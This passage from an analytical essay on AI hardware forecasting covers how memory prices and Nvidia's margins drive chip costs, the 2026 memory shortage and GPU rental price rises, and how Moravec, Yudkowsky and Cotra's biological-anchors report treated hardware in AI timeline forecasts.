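| Memory as in the 20% case, and Nvidia's margin falls from about 80% to 50% | 7.3-fold | 24-fold |

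For 2030, memory accounts for the whole gap between the first row and the three below it. Most of these forecasts fall within or close to the trend's error range, so the two methods differ little over five years but more over ten. If the other parts also stop getting cheaper in 2030, the year transistors stop shrinking in Epoch AI's GPU model, the 41-fold gain forecast for 2035 drops to 15-fold.

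The last row shows that chips would become 2.7 times cheaper, without any technical progress, if Nvidia's margin fell to 50%. Google's TPU v6e already provides 2.6 times as much performance per dollar as the average accelerator bought at the end of 2025, partly because Google pays its manufacturing partners rather than Nvidia's margin. But a fall in margins would be a one-time gain, and chip shortages make it less likely.

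The calculation is crude. Designers may find ways to use less memory per operation, and AI-designed chips could speed up the other parts. Still, it suggests that memory and margins will be more useful to track over the next few years than the transistor counts forecasters have traditionally plotted.

### The memory shortage of 2026

In December 2026, the market research firm IDC expected the average smartphone price to rise by about 29% that year because AI orders were taking up so much of the memory supply. A forecaster could not have predicted this from the transistor count or price-performance of AI chips.

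Extrapolating the DRAM price trend would have shown that prices could rise in some years, though it would not have singled out 2026 either. If yearly shocks follow a normal distribution, Farmer and Lafond's figures for DRAM imply that prices should rise in about one year in eight.

A causal forecaster had better evidence. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. With AI computing sales growing 2.5-fold a year, memory makers would have to expand very quickly or take capacity from other customers. According to TrendForce, memory makers have increasingly shifted production to memory for AI systems, leaving less for everyone else.

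Epoch AI's analysis of 2025 is retrospective, so it doesn't show that anyone used this reasoning to forecast the shortage. It also identifies two bottlenecks, memory and packaging, but only memory's share of costs grew. TSMC increased its packaging capacity about fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, and packaging fell from 19% to 15% of component costs. To predict which bottleneck's share would grow, a forecaster would have needed to know how fast the supply of each could expand.

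The price of AI computing rose too. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports, citing the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, that the cost of renting an H100 had risen 35% since January 2026. Rents had risen 160% for the H200, which has more memory, and 120% for the B200. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year.

Other data also show rental prices rising, but not always by the same amount. 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*, a Taiwanese news report, cites figures from the data firm Silicon Data showing that the H100 rose from just under $2 an hour to nearly $3 by August, while the B200 rose much less, from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual transactions put the H100 at $2.74, while the median advertised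 rate was $3.53.

Purchase prices also rose. The New Indian Express reports that Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU, went from about $8,565 at its March 2025 launch to $16,000. *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (2026) notes that Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its planned $190 billion in capital spending to higher component prices.

The cost of memory explains only a small part of the higher rents. If the memory in a B200 doubled in price, the extra $2,900 would add about 8% to the chip's price. An H100 already in a data centre needs no new memory, yet its owner can charge more because customers can't get enough newer chips. A causal model that only added up manufacturing costs would therefore have missed most of the rise. To predict it, the forecaster would also have had to compare demand with the number of chips factories could deliver.

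Extrapolation did badly too. A 35% rise in the H100's rental price means that a dollar buys 26% less computing from the same chip. The trend implied 49% more after a year. The two differ by a factor of two, which is more than two standard deviations for a one-year forecast (a factor of 1.7). The comparison is rough because the trend is for buying new chips, while the H100 figure is for renting an old one. Epoch AI's dashboard still gave 49% in November 2026, but its series ends in 2025 and assigns most chips one fixed price, so it cannot show the shortage.

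### How AI forecasters have treated hardware

People have long used hardware forecasts to predict when machines will match human intelligence. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec estimated from the circuitry of the retina that the brain performs the equivalent of about 10 trillion operations per second. He extrapolated the growth of computing power and expected supercomputers of that speed by 2010, with human-level AI at about the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed before 2010, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky later dated such machines to 2008, although Japan's Earth Simulator had already passed that speed in 2002.

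In 2021 Yudkowsky used Moravec's forecast to criticise a newer one. He argued that forecasters could extend a graph of computing power but knew little about how fast algorithms would improve or how much computing a given level of knowledge would require. Ignorance of either was enough to make the predicted date unreliable.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors used quantities from biology, such as the processing power of the brain, to estimate how much computing it would take to train an AI with human-level general abilities. Cotra then forecast when developers could afford that much computing, with a central estimate in the 2050s. Her hardware forecast combined trend extrapolation with causal reasoning. She assumed that the price of computing would halve about every 2.5 years, but that physical and economic limits would make it level off after it fell by a factor of about a million.

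Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compared Cotra's inputs with what happened, relying on a 2025 assessment by John Crox that used Epoch AI's data. Her forecasts of hardware prices and spending were close. Algorithms, however, had become about three times as efficient each year, whereas she had expected an improvement of about 30%. Crox's recalculation with the newer figures moved the date to 2030. Nobody can yet check that date, but the measured inputs show where the forecast went wrong:

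| Input | Growth per year in the forecast | Growth per year in later data | Error after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | 32% | 49% | 1.8-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 30% | 200% | 65-fold |

The hardware row uses Epoch AI's newest trend. Measured against the older estimate of 30% a year, Cotra's assumption was almost exactly right. Alexander reports that she expected effective computing, which combines all the inputs, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of that gap came from algorithms. Most of the rest came from spending and from longer training runs, which she had ignored.

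Plain extrapolation would have given Cotra a more accurate forecast here. Her main source on algorithms had found that the computing needed for an image-recognition task halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She assumed, reasonably, that progress would be slower for general AI, partly because researchers could not yet measure their progress on it directly.

Neither Alexander nor *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* (2026) blames the hardware forecast for the error in Cotra's model. Alexander concluded that the model was largely sound and that one badly estimated input caused the error. The essay blames the method, arguing that averaging several estimates doesn't help when the process that produces them is disconnected from reality. One of Cotra's anchors, for instance, was all the computation done by animals during evolution, most of it by nematode worms. The essay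 also argues that letting models use more computing on each answer changed how AI improves, as Yudkowsky had warned, but Alexander considered that change too small to explain the error.

Alexander also quotes the researcher Marius Hobbhahn, who objected that Cotra used a single value instead of a range for the halving time of computing prices. Hobbhahn was right that this made the forecast look too certain, but the forecast date did not depend much on hardware prices. With total effective computing growing 3.6-fold a year, a fivefold error in the price of computing would have moved the date by only about 15 months.
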